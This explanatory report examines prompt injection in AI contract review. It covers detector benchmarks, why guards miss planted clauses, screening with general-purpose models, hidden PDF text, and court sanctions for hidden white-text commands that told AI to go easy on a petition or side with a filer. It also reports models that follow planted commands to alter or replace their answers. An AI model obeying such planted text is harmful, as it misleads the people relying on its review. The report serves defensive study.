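Heimann and colleagues ran eleven publicly available guards on 683 private and 510 public contracts, all unaltered. Most of these guards read about 512 tokens at a time, so they cut each contract into chunks. They counted a contract as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5, the vendors' default threshold.

The detection test inserted nine passages, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection. Each passage gave instructions to the reviewing model. The test compared each tampered contract with its clean original, because a guard's score can depend mostly on the contract rather than the inserted passage. For several guards, the choice of contract explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

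The researchers' measure, paired AUC, is in effect the share of pairs in which the tampered version scores higher than the original, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A guard could score well on this measure by reacting to any added text, so the researchers also inserted two harmless passages as controls. One was an ordinary notices clause, and the other asked AI reviewers to include the contract's effective date in their answers. A guard that recognises attacks should score near 1 on the attacks and near 0.5 on the controls.

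Each cell in the table gives the result for the private contracts, then the public ones. For the guards, the last column shows recall with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean contracts. Some of the lowest figures in that column are unstable because many contracts had tied scores.

| Detector | False positive rate | Paired AUC, attacks | Paired AUC, controls | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0% / 0% | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.4% / 0.2% |
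| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% / 2.4% | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.7% / 3.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.0% / 0.2% | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.53 | 21.3% / 23.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% / 4.1% | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 2.8% / 2.0% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% / 12.0% | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 4.6% / 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% / 11.8% | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 38.0% / 31.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 86M | 17.4% / 6.1% | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 2.8% / 23.5% |
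| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% / 42.5% | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0% / 2.0% |
| TestSavant | 78.6% / 78.0% | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.57 | 1.3% / 6.3% |
| deepset | 91.4% / 100% | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 1.7% / 2.0% |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% / 100% | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0% / 3.0% |
| Five-pattern search | 0.3% / 0% | – | – | 22.2% / 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.71 | – |
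| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% / 0% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.69 | – |

Two guards flagged every public contract. Prompt Guard 2 22M flagged none, but barely distinguished tampered contracts from clean ones. Horizon Labs' guard had the highest paired AUC, but it also scored well above 0.5 on the controls, so part of its success came from detecting that a contract had changed.

The five-pattern search is a simple program that looks for well-known override phrases. Heimann and colleagues wrote the patterns before scoring any contract. The search wrongly flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones. Its recall was 22.2%, which matches two of the nine passages, presumably the two blunt orders to drop earlier instructions. No guard beat it on both false flags and missed passages. An attacker could easily avoid five phrases, so the comparison is more a criticism of the guards than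 a recommendation of the search.

The ranking of the guards also depended on the subject of the question. When the researchers adapted the passages to a question about confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC on the private contracts rose from 0.37 to 0.77, while deepset's fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A company that tests guards on only one question could therefore choose one that performs poorly on another.

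### Why the guards fail

Heimann and colleagues traced the errors with 504 short sentences that varied one feature at a time. Some contained a harmful request to a reviewer, such as to report a false answer, and others contained a harmless request in the same style. Wolf Defender flagged harmful requests at a rate 28 percentage points higher than harmless ones. The difference was at most 14 points for the other guards, but 94 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 98 for Claude Opus 4.8.

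Most of the guards responded to stock phrases. Adding the best-known override phrase to the start of a sentence raised Prompt Guard 2 86M's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. ProtectAI v2 reacted almost as strongly to "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", a phrase lawyers use routinely. That probably helps explain why it flagged so many clean contracts.

Seven of the eleven guards scored instructions addressed to an AI system lower than the same instructions addressed to "you". The difference was negligible for two of the seven, but Wolf Defender's average score fell by 0.26. Addressing an AI system should instead make an instruction more suspicious, since ordinary clauses address people.

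Surrounding text also weakened detection. Heimann and colleagues scored each passage alone and then inside a contract. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four passages written in the style of a prompt when they were alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts containing them. Surrounding text mattered less for instructions written as contract clauses, because most guards missed those even when they were alone. Two other guards, deepset and DistilBERT, flagged almost any piece of a contract once it was 16 to 24 tokens long, before it reached the end of a sentence.

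Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found similar problems when testing fifteen detectors on the text that AI agents receive from tools such as calendars and customer databases. False positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. Detectors with many false alarms on one of the two agent benchmarks usually had many on the other, but their ability to catch attacks transferred poorly between benchmarks. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on one of the agent benchmarks.

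Liu attributes this to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from the benchmark on which it did best. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in another test, but as short prompts rather than inside tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the wording didn't help.

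Contracts are another kind of text unfamiliar to these guards. Horizon Labs' guard scored highest on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks with under 1% false alarms at its default setting, yet it flagged more than a tenth of clean contracts. Liu's explanation suggests that a guard trained on contracts with planted clauses could do much better than these eleven guards, but Heimann and colleagues didn't train one.

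### Screening with a general-purpose model

Screening with an ordinary language model worked best. Heimann and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 one chunk at a time and asked whether it contained anything planted to manipulate an automated reader. They told the models to consider both an instruction's target and its effect. Opus separated the tampered contracts from their originals almost perfectly in both collections. Haiku came close, but it also flagged the harmless request about the effective date at least 80% of the time.

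The false positive rates for these models are less certain than they appear in the table. Heimann and colleagues describe the rates as covering every contract, but Haiku's published rates of 1.67% and 5.00% don't correspond to whole numbers of contracts out of 683 or 510. They match one and three contracts out of 60, so the two models may have screened only the 60 contracts per collection used in the detection test.

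Using Opus on every chunk is expensive, so the researchers also tried a two-stage screen in which Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. On the 60 private contracts, this caught 90.0% of the planted instructions, with no false alarms on the clean originals or the harmless request. It cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone and less than a sixth as much as Opus alone. Accepting Haiku's verdict only when Haiku was at least 95% confident avoided the extra 0.02 cents, but caught 84.4% of the instructions and flagged the harmless request 65.0% of the time. The researchers didn't measure how long any of these methods takes.

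The second stage can only remove flags, so it can't catch anything Haiku misses. It may also remove correct flags. Both Claude models caught some of the scope claims, but Haiku caught more than Opus, so Opus would probably overrule Haiku on some of them. The guards caught essentially none of these claims.

The wording of the screening question may matter too. Liu asked two small models whether tool output tried to make an assistant do something the user hadn't requested. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, caught more than 60% of attacks hidden in code but only 1% of those that changed how an assistant answered the user's own question. The attacks that changed answers are the closest to a manipulated contract review. The models might have done better with a question about altered answers, but Liu didn't try other questions.

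Heimann and colleagues wrote both the planted passages and the screening prompt, and didn't test passages designed to get past Claude. A screening model reads the planted text too, so an attacker could try to manipulate the screen before the review begins. The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that current models can recognise this kind of attack in contract language, but weaker evidence that they can catch an attacker who is trying to evade detection.

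### Small error rates in long contracts

A guard that wrongly flags 1% of clean chunks may sound accurate. But the median contract in each of Heimann's collections had 13 chunks, and a single false alarm flags the whole contract. If the errors are independent, the chance that a clean contract passes is 0.99 multiplied by itself 13 times. The share of clean contracts flagged is therefore:

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.12

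The guard would flag about 12% of ordinary contracts as suspicious. For the longest contract in the private collection, which has 358 chunks, the chance of a false alarm would be 97%. To flag only 1% of ordinary contracts with 13 chunks, the guard could wrongly flag no more than about one chunk in 1,300.

Real errors aren't independent. A guard that wrongly flags one indemnity clause may flag several in the same contract, which would concentrate the errors in fewer contracts. If each contract has 13 chunks and the guard wrongly flags 1% of chunks, it could flag anywhere from 1% to 13% of contracts, depending on how the errors cluster. *LongPIBench*, which also counts a document as malicious if any segment is flagged, found that detectors either raised many false alarms on long documents or missed many attacks.

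### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company screens 10,000 contracts and ten contain planted text. Ten is illustrative, since nobody knows the real proportion. With Haiku's false positive rate of 1.67%, the screen would flag about 167 of the 9,990 clean contracts. Even if it also caught nine of the ten tampered ones, only about one in 20 flagged contracts would contain planted text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these detectors, cites this imbalance between clean and tampered text as a reason to require a very low false positive rate.

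The company might still find this useful. If a lawyer needs five minutes to check a flagged passage, checking 176 alarms takes less than 15 hours, far less than reading 10,000 contracts. But a lawyer who has dismissed 19 alarms in a row may not look closely at the next. PIGuard, which wrongly flagged 8.6% of the private contracts, would produce more than 860 false alarms on the same 10,000.

A perfect test result doesn't rule out false alarms either. A screen with a true false positive rate of 0.44% would still make no errors on 683 clean contracts about 5% of the time, so zero errors in 683 is compatible with around 40 false alarms in this example. If Opus screened only 60 private contracts, the same calculation allows a rate of almost 5%, or nearly 500 false alarms. A company could narrow this range cheaply by running the screen on several thousand of its own old contracts.

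### Text that people cannot see

Text hidden by formatting, which Heimann and colleagues left out, is easier to detect before software converts the page to plain text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Prompt Guard detected hidden instructions in 25.2% of the files that contained them when it had only the extracted text. A detector that also used details of how the file draws its text, such as position, colour and size, caught 971 of 973 (99.8%). It wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files (4.0%).

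The files in that test were one-page documents generated by a program, so results could be very different for a mixed collection of real contracts. The detector also did poorly on some hiding methods that weren't in its training data. With hidden acrostics, which spell out a message letter by letter, it scored the tampered file higher than its clean partner in only 42.4% of pairs.

A more direct method compares the text layer with the page a person sees. *PhantomLint* describes a tool that first looks for passages resembling known instructions to AI systems. It then makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image with optical character recognition, and reports suspicious words that are in the text layer but not in the image. This works whether the author used white type, tiny type or an altered font.

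The tool found the hidden text in all 113 real documents that contained it, most of them CVs and research papers. It raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers (0.092%) and took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. The perfect recall may overstate how well the tool detects hidden text, because the researcher had found many of those documents by searching for phrases like the ones on the tool's own list.

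PhantomLint keeps false alarms low by checking only text that looks like an instruction, so it would probably miss a contract whose text layer gives 99.9% uptime where the page shows 99%. A tool that compared every word in the text layer with the page would catch this, but it would also report every word that the text recognition software misread. It would also have to ignore the stray spaces common in extracted contracts without ignoring a changed figure. There appears to be no published test of such a tool on contracts.

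*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* describes a scanner that looks for 25 ways a PDF's text can differ from what the page shows. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file, compared with over 20 seconds for making images of the pages and reading them. The scanner's strongest warnings about replaced or hidden text appeared in fewer than 0.5% of ordinary files from the web. Its font warnings were much less useful for academic papers, 6.8% of which triggered them, mostly because common typesetting software omits some font information. The researchers recommend using the scanner to choose files for closer checking, not to block them.

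A company could avoid the text layer by giving the model only images of the pages. This is the strongest defence against hidden text if the system does it every time. None of the 25 tricks worked on Google's Gemini web chat in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, but 21 worked in a document of 120 pages, apparently because the service had switched to extracted text without notifying the user.

Converting a document to images doesn't remove planted text that people can see. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models the same documents as text and as images, with a planted command in each. Every model followed commands to add a marker to its answer less often in images, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still did so 47% of the time, down from 94% in text. Commands to replace the answer worked 78% of the time in images on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.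 Larger type and sharper images made that attack more successful, but contract reviewers need legible pages. Qwen3-VL-8B also became much worse with images at questions that required two separate passages, while most of the other models lost little or no accuracy.

### Checking false statements against their sources

Heimann and colleagues also didn't test plain false statements, but for these they suggest checking each answer against the text it cites. The system built by Hübers and colleagues confirms that a quoted passage is in the file, but this isn't enough, because a planted sentence is in the file too.

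A stricter check tests whether the passage supports the answer. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model draft answers to 185 legal questions and another check each claim against its source. Under a standard that required every citation to match a passage the system had retrieved, 70.8% of the answers were correct, 11.3 percentage points more than with the best alternative. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) instructs the checking model to confirm that quoted words appear on the cited page, and to reject a source that concerns the right topic but doesn't support the specific claim.

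Both methods target mistaken citations, not planted text. In the earlier uptime example, the false report on page 40 fully supports the answer "false", so a check for support alone would approve that answer. The checking model would also have to determine whether the report is a contract term and whether another clause contradicts it.

Brown and colleagues found that a suggested verdict can shape a model's investigation, so the model should probably look for contrary evidence before it sees the proposed answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a procedure that could help, in which the model writes notes with cited passages, locks them, and then scores the text only from those notes. A locked note about the uptime guarantee on page 12 would be harder to ignore, though the false report could also end up in the notes.

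Current systems have trouble citing the right place even without an attack. *ExtractBench* (2026) tests how well systems extract data from business documents. The system that was best at locating the exact words scored 46.4% on that task and 84.9% on finding the right page. Another product's score for finding the right page fell from 61.7% on short documents to zero on long ones. A lawyer checking a long contract may therefore have to search for the evidence as well as judge it.

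### Comparing the contract with a stripped version

For favourable wording, Nogacki proposes a different test in his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec. The model assesses the full contract and then a version that keeps only the definitions, rights, obligations, limits and deadlines. The shorter version leaves out appeals to market practice, decorative citations and statements about how the parties negotiated. If the two assessments differ, a lawyer finds out why. He would like the parties to agree on the shorter text for machine review, while still signing the full one.

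He treats a difference as a sign of possible manipulation, not proof, because the removed text may have mattered legally. He therefore wants a lawyer, not software, to prepare the shorter version. He reports no test of the method.

In the nearest experiment, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a score from an earlier review. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average rating from seven of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell most, by 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a follow-up test, neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the shift in scores. Comparing ratings with and without the note can therefore reveal an influence that instructions to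 the model do not remove.

But Kapetanovic and colleagues knew what they had added, and they repeated each condition hundreds of times. A law firm that ran each version of a contract only once could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the wording. In an experiment by Hwang and colleagues, even neutral paraphrasing changed about a fifth of small models' decisions. If contract reviews were that unstable, comparing versions would raise false alarms on many honest contracts.

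A firm could reduce this problem by running each version several times and adding a third version with a similar amount of harmless text removed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* uses this kind of placebo in its tests of model judges. The extra runs cost little, but preparing the versions takes a lawyer's time, so the method suits a few valuable clauses, such as a limit on liability, better than a collection of 10,000 contracts.

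## Are sanctions, professional duties and human reviewers enough?

Screening software misses some planted text and can do little about ordinary persuasive wording. The remaining safeguards are the law, which may deter people from writing such text, and the person who checks the model's work. In 2026 courts began to punish hidden instructions, and judges easily explained why. Their reasons apply less well to a contract that two companies negotiate in private, especially when the wording is visible.

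### The Brazilian and Connecticut rulings

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, ruled on a routine claim by a man who had worked without formal registration. His lawyers' petition contained white text on a white background instructing AI systems to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. The judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, or about R$84,250, and reported them to the bar. *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the fine at $16,000 and reports that the court's own AI flagged the text. In Lerer's slightly different account, in *When Text Became a Weapon*, a clerk revealed the text by changing the font colour while Galileu, the labour courts' AI system, was processing the file.

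The employer never responded to the claim, so the hidden text had no defence to weaken. The judge held that this made no difference. According to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, the judge treated the wrong as complete once a lawyer filed the text, whether or not it worked. Brazilian procedure normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar, but the judge decided that this protection covers legitimate advocacy but not sabotage of the courts. He didn't punish the client, who had no part in drafting the petition and won part of his claim.

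In the Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, Matthew Elliott had no lawyer. In July 2026 he filed motions with instructions in white three-point type, asking any AI model to agree with him and help reverse an earlier refusal by the court's clerk. The court said it noticed because the motions had more white space than his other filings (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). It warned him about concealed text and ordered him to explain himself, but he hid more messages, including a link to a cartoon clip. He said that the original instructions were an audit of the court's systems and the later messages were a joke.

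Judge Walter Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, and the hidden text had affected no ruling, but Spader said, "The wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). He compared the text to an ex parte communication, a private communication with the judge that the other side can't hear or answer.

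Connecticut's new rules on AI require people to check what their tools produce, but don't mention manipulating other people's tools. Spader therefore relied on the older duty of candour to the court and on the court's inherent power to protect its proceedings. His ruling is an unpublished trial court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

Another reason to punish attempts is that a successful manipulation would look like an ordinary favourable summary, so a rule that required proof of harm would rarely apply.

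Elliott told Koebler that the abuse was hard to identify, because either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever find the text, or a system encountered the text and the audit had worked. This argument leaves out the possibility that a system followed the instruction and nobody noticed. It also doesn't explain why an audit had to ask for a favourable result, since the signs that Collu and colleagues planted in papers could reveal the use of a model without such a request.

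Opposing lawyers might use AI too, as Judge Scott Schlegel points out about the Elliott case, according to Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge*. The same point applies to the Parauapebas text, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. Sagin thinks the text could have worked on the employer's lawyer as well as on the court. If so, the Parauapebas case is the closest of the court cases to an attack on a contract's counterparty.

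### Do the penalties deter?

Brazilian courts had identified 83 cases of hidden commands by November 2026, according to a television investigation covered in RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). The penalties vary widely. A labour appeal court in Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, fined a lawyer 10% of the claim's value plus R$30,000 for a hidden instruction to grant everything the appeal requested. It also referred the lawyer to the bar, the federal police and prosecutors. Rondônia's state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer who was still under investigation (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026).

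The Supreme Court has been more lenient. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer R$5,000 (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). In another case, he and Justice Cristiano Zanin voted for a fine of R$3,242 (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*).

The count of 83 doesn't show whether these penalties deter anyone, because it includes only text that somebody found. The Bahia appeal was dated six days before the Parauapebas ruling, so that lawyer couldn't have learned from the ruling. Elliott ignored a specific warning.

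Whether a fine outweighs the gain from hidden text depends on how often courts catch it. If hidden text raises the chance of winning a claim by two percentage points, for example, a fine of 10% of the claim cancels that gain only when courts catch the text at least one time in five. This calculation is rough because the lawyer pays the fine while the client keeps most of the winnings. It also leaves out the risk of suspension, which gives lawyers much more to lose but doesn't apply to litigants who represent themselves.

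Penalties may also fall on the wrong person. According to RedeTV!, the lawyer whom Moraes fined says he didn't know about the text and has appealed. A lawyer who reused a template or signed a colleague's draft could be unaware of hidden text in it. More people often work on a contract than on a court filing, and both sides may edit it, so it could be harder to identify who added a hidden sentence.

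The penalty can be much more severe for patents. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, point out that American patent examiners use AI to search applications, and that applicants owe the patent office a duty of candour. If a challenger proved that an applicant hid text to deceive an examiner, and that the office would not otherwise have granted the patent, the patent would become unenforceable. The penalty therefore grows with the patent's value. But the challenger would need strong proof of intent, and nobody appears to have lost a patent this way.

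### Visible wording in a negotiated contract

Spader's reasoning doesn't transfer easily to contracts. A supplier negotiating with a customer owes no duty of candour to a court, and no judge supervises the negotiation. Attempted manipulation is also usually not enough for a claim in private law. A customer suing for fraud, for example, generally has to show that it relied on a false statement and lost something as a result.

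The rulings also depend on concealment. Spader wrote that Elliott was free to address AI systems in visible words that everyone could answer. Macia reports that the hidden passage in the case where Zanin voted for a fine contained more than 400 words of argument for the client, along with a suggested outcome. Much of it would have been normal advocacy if it had been printed in ordinary black type. Similarly, a supplier who prints "this limit reflects market practice" in the same type as the rest of the contract is not concealing anything.

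Nogacki accepts that the courts have dealt only with hidden commands, but argues in his article for Kancelaria Skarbiec that existing law could go further. One route is misrepresentation through a third party, which American law already recognises as fraud. Under section 533 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who lies to a third person can be liable to another who acts on the lie, if the liar intended or had reason to expect that the third person would pass it on. Nogacki proposes treating the reviewing model as that third person, much like an interpreter who translates legal language for the customer, though no court seems to have done this.

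His proposal would work best against a false statement of fact, such as the report of a joint legal review on page 40 in the uptime example. The supplier knows this is untrue, and the software passes the false conclusion on to the customer. The proposal would work less well against "a balanced allocation of risk", which is an opinion, and hardly at all against a true statement about market practice.

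The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 has a similar limit. It forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to others while representing a client, and its comments add that a partly true but misleading statement can count as false. But the comments say that lawyers generally have no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts, and that people don't ordinarily treat some statements in negotiation, such as estimates of value, as statements of fact. The rule applies only to lawyers, in states that have adopted a version of it, and a breach leads to professional discipline but doesn't by itself undo the contract.

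Bush and Gray think that a lawyer who hides instructions in correspondence to manipulate a counterparty's AI could breach duties of candour and fairness. Suppliers and job applicants without lawyers aren't bound by those duties, though they could face claims for fraud or unfair competition.

Unconscionability, the third doctrine, allows a court to refuse to enforce an unfair contract term. Courts consider both how the parties reached the agreement, including any surprise or oppression, and how harsh the term is. The harsher the term, the less unfairness a court needs to find in how the agreement was reached, and vice versa. Nogacki argues that exploiting a defect in the customer's software is a form of surprise, and calls this "technical unconscionability", which is his own term rather than an established category.

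Nogacki expects persuasive wording to change a model's judgement only on borderline clauses, which makes this argument harder to win. He cites the 2024 experiment by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, in which an invented reference supported the worse of two answers. The reference changed GPT-4's preference in only 4% to 9% of cases when the answers clearly differed in quality, but in 40% when they were close. A borderline term is probably not harsh enough for a court to strike out, particularly in a contract between two businesses.

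### Who is responsible for reading the contract?

The main counter-argument is that the customer should have read the contract. American courts generally hold people to contracts they sign, even if they haven't read them. The customer chose the software, wrote the question and decided how much to rely on the answer. If the supplier were responsible for the software's mistakes, the customer would have less reason to read carefully, and suppliers could face lawsuits over phrases that lawyers have used for decades.

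This is a good answer to a complaint about visible, honest wording, but a poor one to a complaint about hidden text, which the customer had no chance to read. False statements fall in between. A victim of fraud can sometimes recover a loss despite having been careless, but a customer whose own lawyer knew that no joint review had taken place would have trouble claiming that it was deceived by the statement on page 40.

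It would also be hard to sanction a supplier who privately tested a clause on a commercial model. The contract would show no trace of the testing, but the customer could ask in a lawsuit for the supplier's saved conversations with the model, which might help prove intent. The customer would still have to identify a legal rule that the supplier had broken.

Professional duties also give the customer's lawyers a reason to read carefully. Bush and Gray argue that lawyers who don't screen incoming documents or verify important AI output may breach their duties of competence and supervision. They say "may" because this too is an interpretation of general rules.

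Other legal systems could reach different results. Nogacki points to the Polish Civil Code, which lets a party escape a contract induced by fraud even if the mistake was not about the contract's content. Since 2022 the Code's rule against exploitation has also covered a party's insufficient understanding of the subject. No court has yet applied these provisions to a case involving a manipulated AI tool. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including some that help courts research facts and law, to resist manipulation, but an amendment has postponed these duties until at least December 2027. The high-risk list doesn't include a law firm's contract-review software.

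### Conferences that hid their own prompts

Two machine-learning conferences have used hidden instructions to enforce their rules. The organisers of ICML 2026 put hidden instructions in every submitted paper to catch reviewers who used models when they weren't supposed to. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that this exposed hundreds of reviewers, whose reviews the conference discarded. It also rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its policy. These were presumably the offending reviewers' own papers.

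NeurIPS 2026 forbids reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality. Its organisers planted instructions that told a model to use certain phrases in the review. The organisers haven't published what they found, and say that discussing the instructions in detail would make them less effective.

Some reviewers object that the method damages trust. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote that "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Auer had rejected a paper because he found hidden text in it and thought its authors were cheating, then withdrew the accusation when he found similar text in another paper. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't help when a reviewer marks a paper down without asking. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey argues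 that hidden prompts won't solve the larger problems of peer review. Shah replies that researchers overwhelmingly supported the ICML effort because they were tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from a model.

The chance of a false accusation depends on how often the phrases appear in honest reviews. The examples from NeurIPS sound like ordinary academic prose, so an honest reviewer could use one by accident. If two phrases each appeared in 1% of honest reviews, independently of each other, both would appear in one review in 10,000. ICML received roughly 25,000 papers, and if each had three reviews, a rule requiring both phrases would still flag seven or eight honest reviews. Careful organizers would therefore use rarer phrases, or more of them, and hear the reviewer's explanation before imposing a penalty.

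Companies may want to use the same trick to find out whether a counterparty reads contracts with AI. Nogacki advises against it, because a court might see it as little different from what Elliott did. He thinks it is acceptable for institutions to use such tests if they disclose them openly in their rules. Reviewers at NeurIPS were surprised to find the text, so its organisers may not have met that condition.

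### What a person catches and what a summary hides

The ICML results are also evidence about human review, because the offending reviewers were researchers with the expertise to judge the papers, yet they submitted text that showed signs of a planted instruction. They had already broken the conference's rules, so they were probably less careful than a lawyer whose job is to check a contract. But lawyers also submit AI output without checking it. In *Tov Realty v. Suarez* (2026), the Connecticut Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer for citations that AI had invented, although it found no intent to deceive.

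Researchers who study pilots and doctors call the broader problem automation bias. People follow an automated system's wrong advice and overlook problems that the system didn't report. Nobody seems to have measured how often lawyers make either mistake when they check an AI summary of a manipulated contract.

A lawyer who reads the right page can recognise planted text that a model might accept, as in the uptime example. In Connecticut, a person noticed the unusual white space. In Bahia, Galileu produced an alert, and court staff then confirmed the hidden text by pasting it into a word processor. This suggests that people and software can work well together.

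But a favourable summary can keep the lawyer from reading the right page. Suppose a contract has 80 clauses, and the model marks eight as risky. If a planted sentence makes the model mark a ninth risky clause as safe, a lawyer who reads only those eight will miss it, however skilled they are. Reading ten of the other 72 clauses at random would give only a 14% chance of finding it.

Rules that require human review should therefore specify what the person has to read. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) forbids judges to let AI decide cases without critical review, and Sagin says that Brazilian courts rely more on such review than on filters. In June 2026 the council's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* proposed further measures for preventing, detecting and auditing hidden commands. Bush and Gray advise that a person review the source material, not just the model's output, before relying on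 AI for a consequential decision. That is the right standard, but applying it to a long contract takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

### Better habits and a clause about AI

Lawyers have suggested habits that take less work than reading everything. The strongest case is for asking the narrow questions described earlier, because their answers are the easiest to check.

Asking the model for criticism may help too. Nogacki notes that the attacks by Collu and colleagues failed when the reviewer asked for a negative review. But asking for criticism didn't protect two of the three models that Choi and colleagues tested. A customer could ask for the strongest case against an important clause, but would then need a lawyer to decide which criticisms matter.

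A general warning to the model seems less useful. Sagin recommends telling the model to treat the document only as material to analyse, and calls this simple but effective. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, Collu and colleagues tested a similar warning on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the planted text still raised the average rating from 7.30 to 9.82. Blunt commands had barely changed the same model's grades, so its resistance seems to depend heavily on how the planted text is worded.

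Nogacki also advises lawyers to read the clauses that the model rates best and any that are longer than necessary, since these are where successful persuasion would show. But most clauses in a reasonable contract should get good ratings, so the list could be long. This approach also misses an attack that makes the model report that a clause doesn't exist, since a missing clause has no rating. A firm could instead have a lawyer always read the contract's terms on a few subjects, such as liability and termination, regardless of the model's output.

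Comparing the answers of several models can reveal a clause that one of them has misjudged, but it helps less if they tend to fail on the same documents. If a planted sentence fools each of two models 40% of the time, it fools both 16% of the time when their failures are independent, and 40% of the time when they always fail together. Comparing models also produces false alarms. Two models that each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time, independently, will disagree on 9.5% of untampered contracts. That false alarm rate may be acceptable for a few important clauses, but a person should still read those clauses even when the models agree.

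Finally, the parties could agree on rules about AI. Nogacki proposes a clause in which each side states whether it uses AI to analyse documents, accepts that it should treat the other's documents as untrusted, and promises not to include content addressed to automated systems. One advantage is that a customer suing over a broken promise usually doesn't have to prove intent. But a promise in the final contract takes effect only after the review it is meant to protect, so the parties would need to make it earlier, perhaps in the confidentiality agreement that often precedes negotiations.

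The promise would also forbid harmless directions to AI reviewers while allowing any persuasion not addressed to them. The parties could also ban statements about market practice, but they would then argue about which statements count. A narrower promise that each file's text matches the page a person sees would be easier to enforce because either side could check it.
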